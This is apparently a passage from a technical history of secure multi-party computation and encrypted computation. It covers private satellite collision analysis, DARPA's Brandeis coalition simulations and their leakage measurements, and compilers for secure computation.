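Secure computation replaces both functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. No single polynomial fits the error function well over its whole range, so programmers divide the range into pieces. An ordinary program checks which piece a number falls into and uses the polynomial for that piece, but in secure computation the check would leak information. Krips and Willemson's version therefore prepared the secret number for several possible sizes, calculated the function for each and secretly picked the right answer. In *Optimizing MPC for robust and scalable integer and floating-point arithmetic*, Kerik, Laud and Randmets instead picked the right version of the number first and calculated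 the function once.

Their changes cut a typical polynomial calculation from 89 rounds of messages to 57, and its communication from 27 kilobytes to 7.5. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between servers in different countries, 57 rounds take almost three seconds however fast the computers are. Servers can run independent calculations in the same rounds, but must wait when one step depends on another.

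The relative error in calculating an inverse also fell, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ with the shorter of two number formats. An error of the earlier size in a distance of 7,000 kilometers would be about 900 meters, far more than the miss distances that matter.

### Three servers, two operators or a cloud

In *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, Kamm and Willemson (2013) showed that the full calculation was feasible. They used Sharemind, an MPC system from the Estonian company Cybernetica, but first had to build the floating-point arithmetic. Cybernetica's *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* describes this work as part of PROCEED. Each operator splits its data into three shares and sends one to each of three servers, which calculate on the shares and return the result.

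Kerik and colleagues claim security against only one corrupted server, which must also be semi-honest. Although all three shares are needed to restore a number, the servers also exchange messages when they multiply, and two dishonest servers might learn something from those messages. Rival states would therefore have to choose three hosts, no two of which would cooperate against them.

RAND, a US research organization, examined the idea for the Air Force in *Achieving higher-fidelity conjunction analyses using cryptography to improve information sharing* (Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi, 2014). According to Suh and colleagues, RAND counted the logic operations that a standard numerical method would need under MPC and estimated how long a high-precision version would take, assuming semi-honest parties. RAND did not build a system.

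Two of the RAND researchers then helped build a protocol that the two operators run directly with each other, without an outside server. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) combines garbled circuits with GMW, an older MPC method based on secret sharing and oblivious transfer. The paper proves the protocol secure for semi-honest parties and shows how to add authentication tags that enforce honest behavior during the calculation. This is the most attractive of the designs for two rivals because neither has to trust anyone else's computer.

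Suh and colleagues went back to using a third party, a cloud server. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication well but not the integral for collision probability, so their design estimates the probability by simulation. The server generates many random position errors in encrypted form and counts how many would cause a collision. When a step requires a square root or a division, the server disguises the encrypted number and sends it to one of the operators to do the calculation. For example, to get an encryption of 1/10 from an encryption of 10² = 100, the server picks a secret factor, say 3, and multiplies the encrypted number by 3² to get an encryption of 900. The operator decrypts 900, calculates 1/√900 = 1/30, encrypts the result and sends it back. The server multiplies this by 3 to get an encryption of 1/10, without the operator seeing any number but 900.

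| | Sharemind prototype, later ShareSat | Two-party protocol, 2016 | Encrypted simulation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculates | Three servers | The two operators | The two operators and a cloud server |
| Security assumption | Semi-honest servers, no two of which collude | Semi-honest operators, with optional tags against cheating | Semi-honest parties and a neutral server |
| Precision | In 2026 tests, satellite positions to within about 3 centimeters on average | High-precision numerical integration | Error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples |
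| Running time | About 7 minutes per conjunction in ShareSat | "A few minutes" on an ordinary laptop | Design only, not timed |

The times are not directly comparable, because ShareSat's seven minutes include finding the moment of closest approach. Scientific American reports that the protocols developed for DARPA take 90 seconds, compared with milliseconds for an unprotected calculation. That is tens of thousands of times slower, but the delay hardly matters for a single pair of satellites if the warning comes hours or days ahead.

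The simulation would probably be much slower than its simple arithmetic suggests. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a million samples would produce about 100 collisions, giving an error of around 10 percent. Each sample requires comparing two numbers, either under encryption, which is slow, or by having an operator compare disguised versions of them. The design also depends heavily on the server, which receives both operators' data in two layers of encryption and removes the outer layer. One of the operators holds the key to the inner layer, so it could read its rival's position if it colluded with the server. Suh and colleagues admit that a politically neutral server may not be available and hope to eliminate the need for one.

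### What a correct answer gives away

Suppose operator A learns that the probability is one in 1,500. A knows where its own satellite will be, so it can tell that B's will pass close by at a certain time. If A also knows the sizes and uncertainties, it can solve the formula for the miss distance and get 200 meters. If the probability is practically zero, A learns only that B's satellite will not be near its own. Operators therefore reveal the most when the danger is greatest, which is also when they have the best reason to accept the disclosure.

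Repeated queries are a more serious problem, because A could ask about satellites that do not exist. Suppose A enters an invented orbit for a satellite with a radius of one kilometer and a position error of ten kilometers, which are so large that the size and position error of B's satellite barely affect the result. Both figures are 100 times those in the earlier example, so an answer of one in 1,500 now means that B's satellite passes 20 kilometers from the invented one. Several such answers for different orbits would locate B's satellite, and answers for other times would reveal its path.

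The operators could limit the number of queries or reveal only whether the risk exceeds a threshold. A threshold alone is as weak here as it was for the hospital berths. If A can vary the size of its imaginary satellite, it could halve the range of possible distances with each answer, narrowing 1,000 kilometers to about one in ten queries. A better defense is for the protocol to check A's inputs and reject a satellite two kilometers wide, or an orbit far from any object in the public tracking catalogs. These checks would have to run inside the encrypted calculation and would slow it down.

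Even two honest operators may need to run the encrypted calculation several times, because a high collision probability does not settle which of them should move. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that a working collision-avoidance system also has to reconcile different tolerances for risk and help operators communicate and coordinate their maneuvers. The operators could tell each other their plans, which would disclose part of their future orbits, or test each planned maneuver with another encrypted calculation.

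### False and mismatched orbits

Like any secure computation, the protocol does not check whether its inputs are true. If the best estimates in the earlier example had put the two satellites on a direct collision course, the probability of collision would be about one in 200. If B then reported a position 500 meters to the side, the calculation would return about one in 50 million, and A would see no reason to move.

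B has less reason to lie here than a navy that understates its hospital berths, because its own satellite would be in the same collision. It might still lie to hide a military satellite's position, especially if it intends to move out of the way itself. It could also exaggerate the danger to make A burn fuel. Others can track satellites from the ground and would probably detect a lie of several hundred kilometers, but a lie of 500 meters could fall within the error of public tracking and may still be enough to change the decision.

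An honest mistake can do the same damage. Suh and colleagues warn that both operators must give their positions for the same instant, because nobody can see a mismatch in the encrypted data. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometers per second, so a one-second difference between the operators' clocks would cause a position error of about 7.5 kilometers. A trusted third party who could read both files would have a good chance of spotting the mistake.

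### ShareSat in the laboratory

When PROCEED was ending, Scientific American reported that a proof of concept was ready but that nobody was using the protocols in practice. Cybernetica returned to the idea in January 2024 with ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency (ESA) and due to end in June 2025. In *Decade of Advancement*, Valdma and Veskus (2025) describe ShareSat as an improved version of the PROCEED prototype. They also planned to test the original prototype again on modern hardware. An ESA analyst quoted by Cybernetica said that operators need to share data such as trajectories when satellites pass close to each other, but that not all operators can do so openly. Cybernetica also wants to include the owners of tracking catalogs.

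ShareSat starts from standard files that list a satellite's position and velocity at regular intervals, usually about a minute in the tests. It lines up the two trajectories in time and finds the interval in which the satellites come closest. It then checks about 100 points within that interval and calculates the collision probability at the point where the satellites are closest. The participants learn which objects are involved, the collision probability and the time of closest approach.

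Positions between the listed points must be interpolated, and the early version drew a straight line from one point to the next. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) tested this method and a more accurate one on four real trajectories from ESA. The test removed a known point, estimated it from its neighbors under encryption, and compared the result with the original.

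| Points used | Average position error | Average velocity error | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (straight line) | 15.2 kilometers | 16.9 meters per second | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 4 | 22 meters | 25 millimeters per second | 6.8 milliseconds |
| 6 | 3 centimeters | 0.2 millimeters per second | 15.6 milliseconds |

Only the six-point method met the accuracy target of one meter in position and one millimeter per second in velocity. Removing a point doubled the normal gap, so the straight-line error was larger than it would be in use. That error grows with the square of the gap, but it could still reach almost four kilometers over one minute. The early prototype had shown that the encrypted calculation could run, but with straight lines it could not have given a reliable warning from files like these.

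The gain in accuracy is convincing for these four trajectories, but Varkel did not test how the remaining error affects the collision probability, and recommends trying other types of orbit. The extra time is modest. A long trajectory of 663 points needs about 863 estimates, which would take about 13 seconds at the six-point speed, so most of the seven minutes must go to other steps.

Seven minutes is acceptable for checking one suspicious pair of satellites, but too long for searching through every pair. Ten thousand satellites form about 50 million pairs, and checking them all would take one set of servers more than 600 years. Someone first has to narrow the list using rougher public data. A satellite whose orbit is entirely secret would never appear on the narrowed list unless its owner came forward.

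In October 2025 Cybernetica (2025) placed ShareSat at technology readiness level 4, meaning it had worked in a laboratory. The company said it did not plan to sell ShareSat as a separate service and was looking for a collision-avoidance provider, space agency or mission operator to build it into an existing system. Varkel's work shows that development continued into 2026, but no operator or government has announced that it routinely uses ShareSat or any similar system.

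### How operators exchange collision data instead

Operators mostly rely on the kind of trusted third party that PROCEED was meant to replace. According to Scientific American, the four largest providers of satellite communications gave their orbital data to the company Analytical Graphics, which combined it and warned them of possible collisions. The Space Data Association, a group of satellite operators, has run a shared Space Data Center since 2010. In *10 Years of Change in SSA* (Space Data Association, 2020), it reported that the center was still giving operators information to help them avoid collisions.

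A third party that can read the data can compare thousands of satellites quickly, notice errors and phone the operators involved. For operators willing to trust it, encryption would add delay and remove some of these benefits. Scientific American notes that this trust becomes harder to establish as more companies and countries launch satellites. Secure computation best suits operators who won't share their data with a third party, including many military ones, but they would have to accept that its answers reveal some information and that its inputs may be false.

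Participants at a meeting with speakers from the United States, NATO and Europe agreed that progress on sharing data was "more urgent than ever" because one major collision could undo recent improvements in the space environment, according to the AMOS Conference (2026). ESA has also supported a separate project to compare MPC, homomorphic encryption and other privacy techniques for coordinating avoidance maneuvers. The project aims to cut the time that flight engineers spend on this work by 20 to 30 percent.

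## Brandeis and the simulated disaster-relief coalition, 2015 to 2021

The satellite protocols computed the answer to one fixed question for two operators. Members of a coalition ask each other many different questions as an operation unfolds, and each answer adds to what the asker already knows. From 2015, DARPA's Brandeis program tried to handle this wider problem by combining cryptography, release rules and measurements of leakage, and tested the combination on a simulated typhoon relief operation.

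### Four technical areas and three teams

DARPA (2015) named the program after Louis Brandeis, the American jurist who argued for a right to privacy in 1890. Organizations that shared private data either removed sensitive details first or trusted the recipient to guard the data. DARPA thought both methods were failing. Thieves had recently taken up to 80 million Social Security numbers from a health insurer, and research by Latanya Sweeney had shown that birthdate, zip code and gender are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. The program was meant to provide a "third option". According to Baron, who later managed it, the goal was to build systems in which people could use private data only for its intended purpose.

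DARPA planned three phases of 18 months, each ending with a demonstration of experimental systems. It divided the work into four technical areas:

- Privacy-preserving computation covered the cryptography and differential privacy. One aim, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA to pursue 'revolutionary' privacy tools* (2015), was to make the methods work on data of realistic size.
- Human-data interaction covered ways for people to set privacy rules and understand their effects.
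- Experimental systems covered the platforms on which researchers combined and tested the tools.
- Metrics and analysis covered the measurement of how much privacy a system preserved.

Raytheon BBN's *Privacy-Enhanced Android Research and Legacy Systems (PEARLS)* (2021) recounts that the contractors sorted themselves into three teams at their first meeting. Raytheon BBN led the mobile team, which built a version of Android that can give an app a zip code instead of an exact location. The team had first planned a single app that would show all emergency services the same picture of a crisis. It narrowed this plan after finding that each agency ran its own command center and used a joint one only to coordinate with the others. The team also spent three rounds on matching faces without exposing the photographs, until Baron stopped the work because the method lacked a sufficient mathematical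 guarantee of privacy.

The sensor team equipped more than 30 buildings at the University of California, Irvine. Its system, TIPPERS, controlled who could use the resulting data about people's movements. The US Navy later tried TIPPERS in exercises. *Privacy Cognizant IoT Environment for the Brandeis Program* (Mehrotra, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in detail.

The enterprise team worked on sharing between large organizations, including nations. The research institute SRI International led the team under a contract it put at $8.5 million. The software company Galois had a separate $6.3 million contract for an encrypted database called Jana, according to Route Fifty's *Galois wins DARPA funding for private data as a service* (2015). Stealth Software Technologies, whose search system had done best in IARPA's pilot, supplied further cryptography.

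### A typhoon, an epidemic and uneven trust

*Privacy Technologies for Controlled Information Sharing in Coalition Operations* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's scenario. A typhoon has damaged three fictional nations, Cebu, Bohol and Siquijor, which the researchers placed on the Philippine islands of the same names. Each nation has five communities, and a deadly infectious disease is spreading among them. Ships from several countries are close enough to bring aid or evacuate people. The countries want to cooperate, but they trust one another to very different degrees.

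Each community and nation has a response coordinator, and an international coordinator handles problems that cross borders. The coalition has three main tasks. It must maintain a shared map of ships, although some countries are not allowed to see where certain ships are or what they can do. It must predict the epidemic without exposing patients' medical records or causing a panic that makes people flee and spread the disease. And it must distribute aid, which requires information about the ships' cargo and the islands' ports.

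The researchers generated the medical data with a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected, recovered or dead. They changed it to follow individuals, so that the database held a record for each simulated person, and to let the disease spread between communities.

The researchers considered only opponents who already have permission to use the system. An authorized user might ask more questions than the job requires, or combine answers to work out something the data owner wanted to hide. This leaves out hackers and thieves, but it suits a coalition because a country that asks for help may be an adversary a year later.

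### Following a request through PRIME

The enterprise team's platform was called PRIME, short for Privacy-preserving Information Mediation for Enterprises. It processed a request in five steps:

1. A coordinator sends a request. A program called SIMON checks who the coordinator is and logs the request. SRI had not invented SIMON for the project, and US Southern Command already used a system built on it to share unclassified information with partner nations.
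2. A second program, Lumen, works out which searches and calculations the request needs.
3. A policy program checks the data owners' rules and returns the conditions that apply to this coordinator.
4. Lumen rewrites the request to comply with those conditions and sends it to the encrypted database or another protected service.
5. Lumen combines the results and returns them to the coordinator. The log records what PRIME released, to whom and for what purpose.

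In an example from Myers and colleagues, a coordinator asks for the name, gender, birthdate and nation of every evacuee who has tested positive for an emerging virus called ZV1. Japan allows access to all of this, the United States withholds birthdates and New Zealand withholds gender. An all-or-nothing system would have to refuse the request. PRIME replaces the request with three narrower ones and merges the answers.

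| Evacuees from | Name | Gender | Birthdate | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Withheld | Yes |
| New Zealand | Yes | Withheld | Yes | Yes |

The rules can also limit which people appear in an answer, for example by excluding children aged thirteen or under. If a coordinator is not allowed to see infections by community, PRIME can repeat the search at the national level and return those totals instead. For example, the coordinator for Bohol sees figures for each community in Bohol but only national figures for Cebu and Siquijor.

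Field-level rules are more flexible than marking an entire document NOFORN, but they do not prevent inference. New Zealand withholds gender but releases first names, which reveal most people's gender. A system also has to control the conditions used in a search, not just the fields it returns. If a coordinator could search for infected Americans born before 1950, the results would reveal that everyone listed was born before then, even without the birthdate column.

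PRIME reads each request in the clear, whereas IARPA's search systems hide the query. PRIME can therefore apply much more detailed rules, but whoever runs it can see what every country is asking. In the 2017 version, Lumen also had to finish some calculations that the encrypted database could not perform. Myers and colleagues acknowledged that the intermediate results could leak and proposed moving that work to the user's computer. Until then, the coalition would have needed an operator that all its members trusted with their questions and parts of the answers.

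### Who delivers aid, and to which port

For some tasks the coalition needs a joint decision based on everyone's secrets. One of these is matching aid providers to communities. Suppose provider i has Rᵢ tonnes of food, community c needs M_c tonnes, and x_ic is the amount that provider i sends to community c. A workable plan must satisfy two conditions:

Σ_c x_ic ≤ Rᵢ for every provider, and Σ_i x_ic ≥ M_c for every community.

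The team added a rule that a single provider must meet a community's entire need, but a provider may serve several communities. Each provider also has a private cost for each delivery, which may include political reluctance as well as fuel. An MPC protocol compares the costs and reveals only who will deliver where.

With two providers, even this result reveals too much if the protocol always picks the cheaper one. Suppose delivering to a community costs provider A 100 units. If B gets the job, A learns that B's cost is below 100. The team therefore had the protocol choose the lower bid only some of the time, with a probability P that the coalition sets.

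If P is 80 percent and either provider was equally likely to be cheaper, there is only an 80 percent chance that the winner's bid was the lower one. In exchange for this uncertainty, the coalition pays for the more expensive delivery one time in five. The uncertainty also shrinks with repetition. If B is cheaper on ten similar deliveries, it will win about eight of them. Each win multiplies by four the odds that B is cheaper, and each loss divides them by four, so after eight wins and two losses the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. Random choice can protect a single bid, but it gives little protection when the same two countries bid every day of a relief effort.

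By 2019 the team was also using MPC to schedule ships at ports. In the version Baron presented, ships from three nations have to dock at ten ports before a deadline. The aid providers keep each ship's location, maximum speed and draft secret. The country receiving aid keeps its harbors' depths, free berths and unloading equipment secret. A two-party protocol determines which ships can use which ports, and a three-party protocol then assigns the ships. The second protocol is designed to minimize the largest difference in the number of ships between any two ports. With six ships and three ports, two ships would ideally dock at each port, if their drafts and positions allowed it.

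The finished schedule still reveals information about the ships. A ship that has to reach a ten-meter-deep harbor within 24 hours must draw less than ten meters, and if its top speed is 20 knots, it must be within 480 nautical miles. Myers, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Scheduling for Coalition Operations*, studied how MPC could help nations plan such deliveries. Galois' *Measuring the Privacy of Computations* presents a tool that models the entire scheduling procedure. Before the nations run the protocol, the tool estimates how much a schedule is likely to reveal, and afterward it estimates how much the actual schedule has revealed.

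### Counting leakage in bits

Galois' *TAMBA* describes a separate Brandeis project that the company ran to measure privacy. The project measured a data owner's loss of privacy as the amount of information others gain, in bits. An answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities reveals one bit. In general, an answer that leaves a fraction q of them reveals log₂(1/q) bits.

The team applied this to a search for ship berths. A coordinator needs a certain number of berths for injured people and asks each ship whether it has at least that many. If none does, the coordinator asks about half the number, then keeps halving the range in which each ship's capacity could lie. The search ends when the ships' guaranteed minimums add up to the required total.

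Suppose the coordinator needs 32 berths and two ships can arrive in time, X with 22 free berths and Y with 13. The coordinator knows only that each ship has between 0 and 63 free berths, which is 64 possibilities, or six bits, per ship.

| Round | Question to X | X's possible capacity | Question to Y | Y's possible capacity | Bits revealed by each ship so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 32? No | 0–31 | At least 32? No | 0–31 | 1 |
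| 2 | At least 16? Yes | 16–31 | At least 16? No | 0–15 | 2 |
| 3 | At least 24? No | 16–23 | At least 8? Yes | 8–15 | 3 |
| 4 | At least 20? Yes | 20–23 | At least 12? Yes | 12–15 | 4 |

The minimums are now 20 and 12, so the coordinator has found its 32 berths. It has also learned eight of the two ships' twelve secret bits. If a third ship with 40 berths had been nearby, it would have answered yes in the first round, and X and Y would have revealed only one bit each. Myers and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulation, where the countries that helped most also revealed the most information. American ships leaked little when the coalition could do without them and more when it needed their berths.

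The ships could reveal less by running the entire selection as an MPC protocol that outputs only "X and Y together". Everyone would then know that neither ship has 32 berths alone but that together they have at least 32. Of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs of capacities, 496 fit this description, so the result reveals log₂(4,096/496), or about three bits, instead of eight. The coordinator's division of the patients between the ships would reveal some further information.

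Myers and colleagues compared two ways of querying ships about the deadline. The "separate" method first queries each ship about whether it can arrive in time, then about its berths. The "combined" method puts both conditions in one query, such as "Can you arrive in time with at least 32 berths?", so a "no" could mean that the ship is too far away or has too few berths.

If the coordinator thinks a ship has an even chance of arriving in time, there are 128 possibilities, two for the deadline times 64 for the capacity. For a nearby ship with 22 berths, the separate method gives a yes and then a no, which reveals two bits. The combined method gives a single no, which leaves 96 of the 128 possibilities and reveals log₂(128/96), or 0.42 bits.

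This advantage lasts until the ship's first yes. When the same ship says yes to arriving with at least 16 berths, the coordinator learns that it is in range and has between 16 and 31 berths. That leaves 16 of the 128 possibilities, so the ship has revealed three bits, the same as it would have by this point under the separate method. The combined method therefore mainly protects ships that never say yes. A nearby ship with no free berths would reveal all seven bits under the separate method but less than one under the combined method, because the coordinator would probably conclude that it was out of range. The drawback is that the coordinator keeps questioning ships that really are out of range.

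### Deciding when to stop answering

A country could use such a count to refuse questions whose answers might reveal too much. Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues (2018), in *What's the Over/Under?*, measure the risk as the probability that an observer could guess the secret in one try. In one of their illustrations, a ship could be at any of 100 equally likely points. Learning that it is near an island leaves 41 points, which raises the chance of guessing its position from 1 in 100 to 1 in 41. The secret's owner sets a maximum probability in advance. The system refuses a question if any possible answer would exceed that maximum, even if the true answer would be harmless, because a refusal that depended on the true answer would reveal something about the secret.

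This calculation is hard to do quickly for a long series of questions. One method tracks the exact shape of the area where a ship could be, but it becomes very slow as the shapes get more complicated. A faster method draws a box around the area, but the box includes impossible positions, so its estimates are often useless. Sweet and colleagues kept the boxes and tested random points inside them to estimate how many of the positions were possible.

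The researchers tested this on a simulated evacuation with three ships, two of which were in range and had exactly the 500 berths required. The coordinator needed seven pairs of questions about location and capacity. The precise method had not finished after five minutes. Using boxes alone took half a second but could not rule out that the coordinator knew everything. Adding random sampling brought the time to 1.5 seconds and put the coordinator's chance of guessing all the private data at no more than about 2 in 10²⁴, with high statistical confidence.

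The computation is fast enough for a coordinator to use during an operation, but the tiny probability doesn't show a navy the risk to each of its own ships. It is the chance of guessing nine numbers at once, the capacity and two coordinates of each ship. If each number could be anything from 0 to 1,000, an observer who knew one ship's exact capacity and nothing else would still have only about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of guessing all nine.

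The calculation also depends on what the coordinator knew at the start. Sweet and colleagues assumed it knew only the possible ranges. A coordinator that also had a satellite photograph of the ship, or a contact in another navy who had asked different questions, could learn much more from the same answers.

### Jana's three ways of storing data

PRIME kept its records in Jana, which Galois developed with several universities. Jana combined PostgreSQL, an ordinary database program, with SPDZ, an MPC engine. An administrator decided in advance how to store each field (Archer, Bogdanov and colleagues, *From Keys to Databases*, 2018).

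| Form of storage | How Jana searches it | What an intruder in the database could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | PostgreSQL searches it normally | Everything |
| Encryption that preserves equality or order | PostgreSQL compares the encrypted values | Which values are equal, or which are larger |
| Encrypted secret shares | SPDZ compares the values without revealing them | Almost nothing about the values |

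Suppose a coordinator asks for the names of ships with more than ten free berths. If Jana has stored the berth counts with order-preserving protection, PostgreSQL can find the ships itself. If Jana has stored them as secret shares, PostgreSQL cannot compare them with ten, so it has to pass every ship's name and berth count to SPDZ. SPDZ makes the comparisons and sends the result in shares to the coordinator's computer, which combines them. An administrator could also store the same field in two forms, which gave Jana a choice of methods but increased the leakage.

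The faster encryption can reveal a great deal. If equal values look the same when encrypted, an intruder can count how many patients are in each of the four disease states and guess that the largest group is the susceptible one. Revealing order is even more dangerous for positions. *Jana* reports a test on the latitudes and longitudes of 21,000 road intersections. Someone who knew only the order of the encrypted coordinates and the borders of the region could place 30 percent of the intersections to within 50 kilometers. The test assumed an ideal scheme of this type, and real ones may leak more, so a navy that stored its ships' positions this way would be taking a serious risk.

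Secret shares avoid this leakage as long as no attacker controls a majority of the computers that run SPDZ, but they are slow. Myers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some configurations of Jana could handle only about 5,000 records in tables that users searched often. A year later, Archer and colleagues reported tables of up to 500,000 records and response times from under a second to several minutes, depending heavily on how much leakage the administrator allowed. They called their assessment "ad hoc and subjective". Sarwate's slides from about the same period give response times from seconds to hours.

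Jana was also poorly suited to the coalition's questions. A sample query in Galois' *Jana* (2017) retrieves everyone in Cebu City who had caught the disease by a certain date and had not recovered or died. This required joining five tables, then joining them again in a second query to find the people to exclude. An ordinary database uses an index to jump to the matching rows. As in private information retrieval, a fully hidden calculation cannot skip rows. The simplest way to join two tables is then to compare every row of one with every row of the other, which takes 25 million comparisons for two tables of 5,000 rows each.

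When the project ended, Galois (2020) called the performance of queries on secret shares disappointing. On realistic data, queries with many joins or nested parts ran up to 10,000 times slower than they would have without protection. At that rate, a search that normally takes a tenth of a second would take almost 17 minutes, which might be acceptable for a daily report on the epidemic but not for a coordinator who needs to try several searches while ships wait. The leakage from the faster encryption also proved "surprisingly stubborn", although the team developed new techniques to reduce it. Jana's main purpose was to study this conflict between speed and privacy, and it succeeded in showing how severe it was.

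### Adding noise to the epidemic counts

Search results could still expose a patient. In the scenario, an epidemiologist is allowed to see patients' genders and birthdates but not their names. If the number of infected people rises by one just after a new record arrives, the epidemiologist knows that the new patient is infected and can probably identify them from the other details. Jana could therefore apply differential privacy to counts, sums and averages.

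Jana generated the noise inside the MPC engine, so the computers running the engine never saw the exact count. The engine drew each random number by flipping simulated biased coins. If it kept flipping until a coin came up heads, its running time would reveal information about the size of the noise. Using a fixed number of flips would avoid this, but it would also limit the size of the noise and slightly weaken the privacy guarantee.

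Repeated questions were harder to protect against. Sarwate gives the example of a count that should be within 10 of the truth 90 percent of the time. An analyst who asked for the count 100 times, got fresh noise each time, and averaged the answers would usually be within one of the truth. The standard defense is a privacy budget, which limits how much an analyst can learn in total. Archer and colleagues found that users had little intuition for how to set or spend such a budget, and Galois listed this among the problems that persisted throughout the project.

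### Function secret sharing

Stealth's contribution to Brandeis, PULSAR, collected statistics from many people without recording any one person's data. The mobile team used it to show how crowds were moving, and PRIME used the same technique to add up epidemic figures by community or nation.

Suppose two servers count the phones in each cell of a map. On a map with four cells, a phone in cell 3 needs to add the list 0, 0, 1, 0 without revealing its location to either server. It could split each number into two random shares, as the navies did with their hospital berths, and send one list of shares to each server. But on a map with a million cells, each phone would have to send two million numbers. With function secret sharing, the phone instead sends each server a short key, from which the server calculates its list of shares. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai (2020) define the method as splitting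 a function f into parts with f = f₁ + … + f_m, so that anyone who lacks even one part learns nothing about which function it is. For the map, f is a point function, which equals 1 at the phone's cell and 0 everywhere else.

Raytheon BBN tested PULSAR with groups of 100 to 1,000 simulated phones, and Stealth improved its speed over three versions. Like the other systems, PULSAR depends on servers that do not collude, because its two servers could together combine the keys from a single phone and find its cell. The map can also reveal the location of a person who is alone in a cell, so PULSAR protects people in a crowd better than a single boat at sea.

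### What the simulation left open

The scenario used invented nations, patients and ships, and the researchers did not have to persuade real governments to agree on rules, choose hosts for the servers or accept a given number of bits of leakage. The experiments are good evidence that PRIME's parts could work together and that the team could measure some of the leakage, but much weaker evidence about whether countries would use such a system. Galois also built prototypes with simpler tools, including one that used private set intersection to keep navies on exercise out of each other's way, and it tried Jana in a civilian policy study.

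Myers and colleagues named several unsolved problems. Most of their tools worked on orderly tables, while military staff mostly use reports, images, sound recordings and slides, much of which changes constantly. It is difficult to write a rule about "birthdate" for a photograph or a radio message, or to calculate how many bits it reveals. Streaming data was still a research topic years later. *Streaming Function Secret Sharing and Its Applications*, by Song, Bai and colleagues, applies function secret sharing to statistics from users of software and online services.

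SRI International says it later built add-ins for Microsoft Word and Excel that encrypt each paragraph according to who may read it. Each reader's key contains attributes such as nationality, role and clearance, and opens only the paragraphs those attributes permit. An author can send everyone the same file instead of preparing a separate version for each ally. This automates the old practice of writing a shareable version below a tearline, but someone still has to mark every paragraph correctly, and a reader can copy whatever the key opens.

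The team had also not settled who should be allowed to write the rules. In the simulation, a nation's rules overrode those of its communities. This works if everyone accepts the nation's authority, but it is less clear whose rules should apply between nations. PRIME's published query for evacuees finds the responsible nation through the evacuee's community, so an American living in a Japanese community would presumably come under Japan's rules. The coordinator would then see the birthdate that the United States wanted to withhold. Another Brandeis project, SRI International's *PRiSMS*, designed screens to help officials write rules and understand the risks of sharing. Such screens can show officials that two countries' rules conflict, but the countries still have to agree on whose rule applies.

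## Easier tools and faster chips for encrypted computation, 2016 to 2026

While Brandeis was still running, IARPA and DARPA began work on two suspected obstacles to wider use. Only cryptographers could build secure computation systems, and the systems were slow, in Jana's case up to 10,000 times slower than an ordinary database. IARPA paid for programming tools that would do much of the cryptographer's work, and DARPA paid for specialized chips. Both problems were real, but neither was clearly the main reason so few agencies used the technology.

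### RAMPARTS and the shortage of experts

IARPA started with RAMPARTS, a one-year, $1 million study by Galois, according to GCN (2017). Galois and the New Jersey Institute of Technology were to find out whether a larger program on easy-to-use homomorphic encryption was feasible. David Archer, who led the study, told Route Fifty that programmers resist new security tools because learning them slows their work, and employers judge programmers on their output.

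A programmer who uses homomorphic encryption directly has to express the whole calculation as operations that the encryption supports, usually additions and multiplications. The programmer also has to decide how to represent ordinary numbers and how large to make the ciphertexts, the encrypted versions of the data. If the ciphertexts are too small, the result may be unreadable or the encryption insecure, and if they are too large, the program runs more slowly than it needs to.

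*Ramparts* (Archer, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that makes these choices automatically for programs written in Julia, a language for scientific computing. On a sample image-processing task, its programs ran more than ten times faster than those of Cingulata, an earlier tool. But *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Compilers* (2021), a survey of such tools, notes that RAMPARTS was not publicly available and could handle only polynomial functions. Polynomial functions suit adding up hospital berths, but not finding which of two ships has more. RAMPARTS also could not pack many numbers into one ciphertext, a standard way to save time.

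### From ordinary code to a protocol

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler for secure computation must also remove any program behavior that would reveal the data. *HACCLE* (Bao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes one that a team led by Purdue University built with IARPA funding.

Suppose three ships have 22, 13 and 40 free berths, and their owners want to know only the largest number. An ordinary program stores the first number as m, the largest so far. It then compares m with the second number and then the third, replacing m each time the new number is larger. HACCLE would process such a program in three steps.

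1. **Code.** The programmer marks which numbers are private, who owns them and who may see the result. The compiler rejects a program that would print a private number.
2. **Circuit.** In an ordinary program, the computer replaces m only if the next number is larger, so anyone watching could see which ship was ahead. The compiler therefore turns the "if" into arithmetic. For the next number y, it calculates a secret value b, which is 1 if m is less than y and 0 otherwise. The new m is b × y + (1 − b) × m. For 22 and 13, b is 0 and m stays at 0 × 13 + 1 × 22 = 22. For 22 and 40, b is 1 and m becomes 1 × 40 + 0 × 22 = 40. The computer performs the same steps in both cases.
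3. **Protocol.** The compiler rewrites the circuit for a particular cryptographic method. With secret sharing, each multiplication becomes an exchange of messages. With garbled circuits, the compiler breaks the numbers into bits and the arithmetic into logic gates. With homomorphic encryption, it produces calls to an existing encryption library.

The compiler can also rearrange the work. Comparing 1,024 ships one after another takes 1,023 rounds. A knockout tournament makes the same number of comparisons but runs many at once, so it takes only ten rounds. If each round took half a second between distant servers, the answer would arrive in five seconds instead of eight and a half minutes. Bao and colleagues cite gains of 1,000 to 10,000 times from good implementation techniques, so the shortage of experts was one cause of slow programs.

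Some ordinary code remains slow however well the compiler works. As in private information retrieval, a program that looks up a secret position in a list has to touch every entry. Loops are also awkward, because the number of repetitions could reveal something about the data. The programmer has to set a maximum, and the loop always runs that many times. Bao and colleagues' sample program for finding the greatest common divisor of two secret numbers allows five repetitions, which is enough for their example, 5 and 15. For 21 and 34, it would stop too early and return 3 instead of 1. A programmer without training in cryptography could easily set the maximum too low.

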